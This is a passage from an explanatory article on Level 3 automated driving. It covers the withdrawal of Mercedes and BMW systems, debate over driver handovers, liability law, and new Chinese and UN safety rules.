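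At first, drivers could use it only in traffic jams and heavy traffic. An update approved in December 2024 raised the limit to 95 km/h and allowed its use in flowing traffic, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h*. Mercedes offered it on two expensive saloons, the S-Class and the electric EQS. The starting price for the system was €5,950, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024). The car had more than 35 sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the driver did not respond to increasingly urgent takeover requests, the car braked to a standstill with its hazard lights on, according to Safe Car News.

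The more limited American version worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to WardsAuto, and cost $2,500 a year.

In early 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class and halted the American programme. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that few customers would pay several thousand euros for a system that had many restrictions, a top speed of 95 km/h, and could require them to take over within seconds. According to InsideEVs, Mercedes spokesperson Tobias Mueller told The Verge that the company did not want to sell a system with little benefit to customers, and that a better one would follow in two or three years. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the lidar and later went bankrupt.

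A rough calculation shows why demand was weak. A commuter who spends ten minutes of every working day in conditions where Drive Pilot works could use it for 110 hours over three years of 220 working days each. At a price of €5,950, that is €54 for each hour of reading or watching films.

These reasons concern money and convenience, so the suspension is not evidence that handovers went well or badly. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many takeover requests the cars made, how many drivers missed them, how many crashes followed and how far the cars drove. Manufacturers could collect much of this data, because cars approved under Regulation 157 must carry a recorder that logs interactions between the system and the driver.

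### BMW and Stellantis

BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 on its 7 Series in March 2024 and dropped it from the revised model two years later. It worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways. BMW Group advertised it as reliable even in the dark, but it did not work in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C, according to BMWBlog. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* gives its price as €6,000, compared with €1,450 for the Level 2 package on BMW's iX3. The Level 2 package lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. BMW said demand was too low for Personal Pilot L3 to be profitable, and that it would return to higher levels of automation when it had a workable business model.

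Analysts at TechInsights agree that the price and the narrow conditions put buyers off, but doubt that this is the whole explanation. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) says that BMW had managed the handover problem rather than solved it. The same could be said of any car that meets Regulation 157, because the ten seconds and the automatic stop limit the harm when a driver is not ready but do not make the driver any readier.

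Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot, Fiat and other brands, never put its Level 3 system on sale. In February 2025 it announced that the technology was ready. Six months later, three people familiar with the programme told Reuters that the company had shelved it because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand (*Exclusive-Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions*, 2025). Stellantis gave limited demand as the only reason and maintained that the technology was "available and ready to be deployed".

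### Is Level 3 worth building?

Reuters reported in February 2026 that Ford plans to sell an eyes-off system on affordable electric cars from 2028, and that General Motors and Honda have also announced Level 3 plans. Doug Field, then in charge of Ford's electric vehicles and software, argued that such a system can start saving drivers time immediately and at low cost. Manufacturers could also charge for the time saved and recover some of what they have spent on automation.

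Critics object to both the cost and the handover. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed people in the industry and estimated that developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. John Krafcik, a former head of the robotaxi company Waymo, said carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 are finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". Others in the industry think it is unsafe or unworkable to pass control back and forth at all.

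Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said Level 3 is technically difficult because the car has to recognise that it needs a person, warn them, and then keep driving for at least six seconds and probably much longer. He thinks it makes more sense to build a Level 4 car that works in enough conditions to be useful.

This leads to the most interesting argument against Level 3, which is that a car good enough for it hardly needs a driver. It runs as follows:

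1. The driver may be looking away when something goes wrong, so the car must handle whatever happens during the next ten seconds by itself.
2. The driver may never respond, so the car must also be able to stop safely by itself.
3. A car that can do both in every situation within its set conditions does not need a human backup there, which makes it a Level 4 car.

The argument is nearly right, but it overlooks how often the car would have to stop by itself. Suppose a car meets something it cannot handle once every 500 kilometres, and the driver responds to 99 requests out of 100. The car then has to stop by itself once every 50,000 kilometres. Without a driver, it would stop every 500 kilometres, sometimes in a live lane. Automatic stops that are acceptable when rare would be dangerous if they were routine. Regulation 157 also allows weaker performance after a severe failure, whereas a Level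 4 car would still have to cope without help.

A driver who takes over can cause a crash that the car would have avoided by stopping. As the car gets better at stopping in safe places, the benefit of an urgent handover shrinks while the risk of a confused driver stays about the same, so at some point it becomes safer not to ask the driver to take over. A Level 4 motorway car would still have planned handovers, because someone has to drive after the exit, but it could pull into a lay-by and wait if the driver was asleep. On this view, Level 3 makes most sense in slow traffic, where stopping in the lane is fairly safe, but few customers paid for a system that worked only there.

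### Who is liable, and when

The person behind the wheel remains responsible for the driving at Level 2. A Level 3 driver may be reading with permission when the car crashes, so it would be odd to blame them for not watching. WardsAuto describes Level 3 as automation in which "the vehicle assumes legal responsibility". Because a vehicle can't be sued, in practice the claim falls on its manufacturer, or on an insurer who may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

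Regulation 157 governs the approval of cars and leaves drivers' duties to national law, so it does not settle this. German law lets a driver turn away from the traffic while an approved system is driving. The driver must take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request or when it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. Victims can claim against the car's keeper and insurer without first proving whether the driver or the software was at fault.

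The hard cases fall within a few seconds of the request. Suppose the car makes a request at 95 km/h and one of the following happens:

- After two seconds, while the driver is still putting down a book, the car hits something. The system was still driving and should have coped, so the manufacturer is the more likely party to blame.
- The driver takes over after three seconds and swerves into a motorcycle a second later. The driver was in control, but could argue that the car asked too late, or let go before anyone could have understood the situation.
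- The driver ignores the request, the car stops in its lane, and a lorry runs into it. The driver broke the duty to respond, but the manufacturer decided how and where the car would stop.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is clearer about criminal liability. The person behind the wheel cannot be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself, but after a takeover request this immunity lasts only until a set transition period ends. This protects a driver who needs several seconds to respond, but it does not resolve the motorcycle case, where the driver took over early.

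American law is less settled. An article in a Fordham University law journal, cited by Reuters, warned that Level 3 might never reach the market without a quick regulatory solution. In the Benavides case, a jury divided the blame for a Level 2 crash between the driver and Tesla, which suggests that liability need not pass from one to the other all at once. A court may also have to decide whether the driver had a fair chance to take over.

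### China's standard

China is moving towards Level 3 as the German manufacturers retreat. Two models received conditional approval in 2025, and on 4 August 2026 the industry ministry published a compulsory safety standard, GB 44721-2026, which is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles but not automatic parking, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026).

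The standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified driver who is concentrating on the road, which is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. It also specifies when and how a car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. Manufacturers must tell customers what the system cannot do and when the driver's role changes. Inspectors examine the manufacturer's safety processes and the vehicle's safety file, and independent laboratories then test the car on tracks, on public roads and in simulation.

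The Chinese rule also requires Level 3 cars to monitor the driver's ability to take over. Taken literally, this goes further than Regulation 157, which requires a check only of whether the driver is available. Current sensors cannot measure ability directly, so the practical difference depends on what evidence of it inspectors accept.

Ji Xuehong, who studies the car industry at North China University of Technology, expects Level 3 cars to reach large-scale use in China between late 2026 and 2027.

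### The UN's global rule

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved a rule for automated driving that covers more than keeping a lane on a motorway. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, and monitor the cars after sale, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

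The forum adopted identical requirements under two treaties. The 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and Britain, allows a vehicle approved in one country to be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members object.

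The new rule deals mainly with driverless vehicles, but draft guidance from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, provides for one class of system that can pass control to a "fallback user". GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) covers a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the new rule. That would give manufacturers of Level 3 cars a second route to approval. The UN working party is still amending Regulation 157, and in 2026 it supported a change for cars that cross a national border with the system on.
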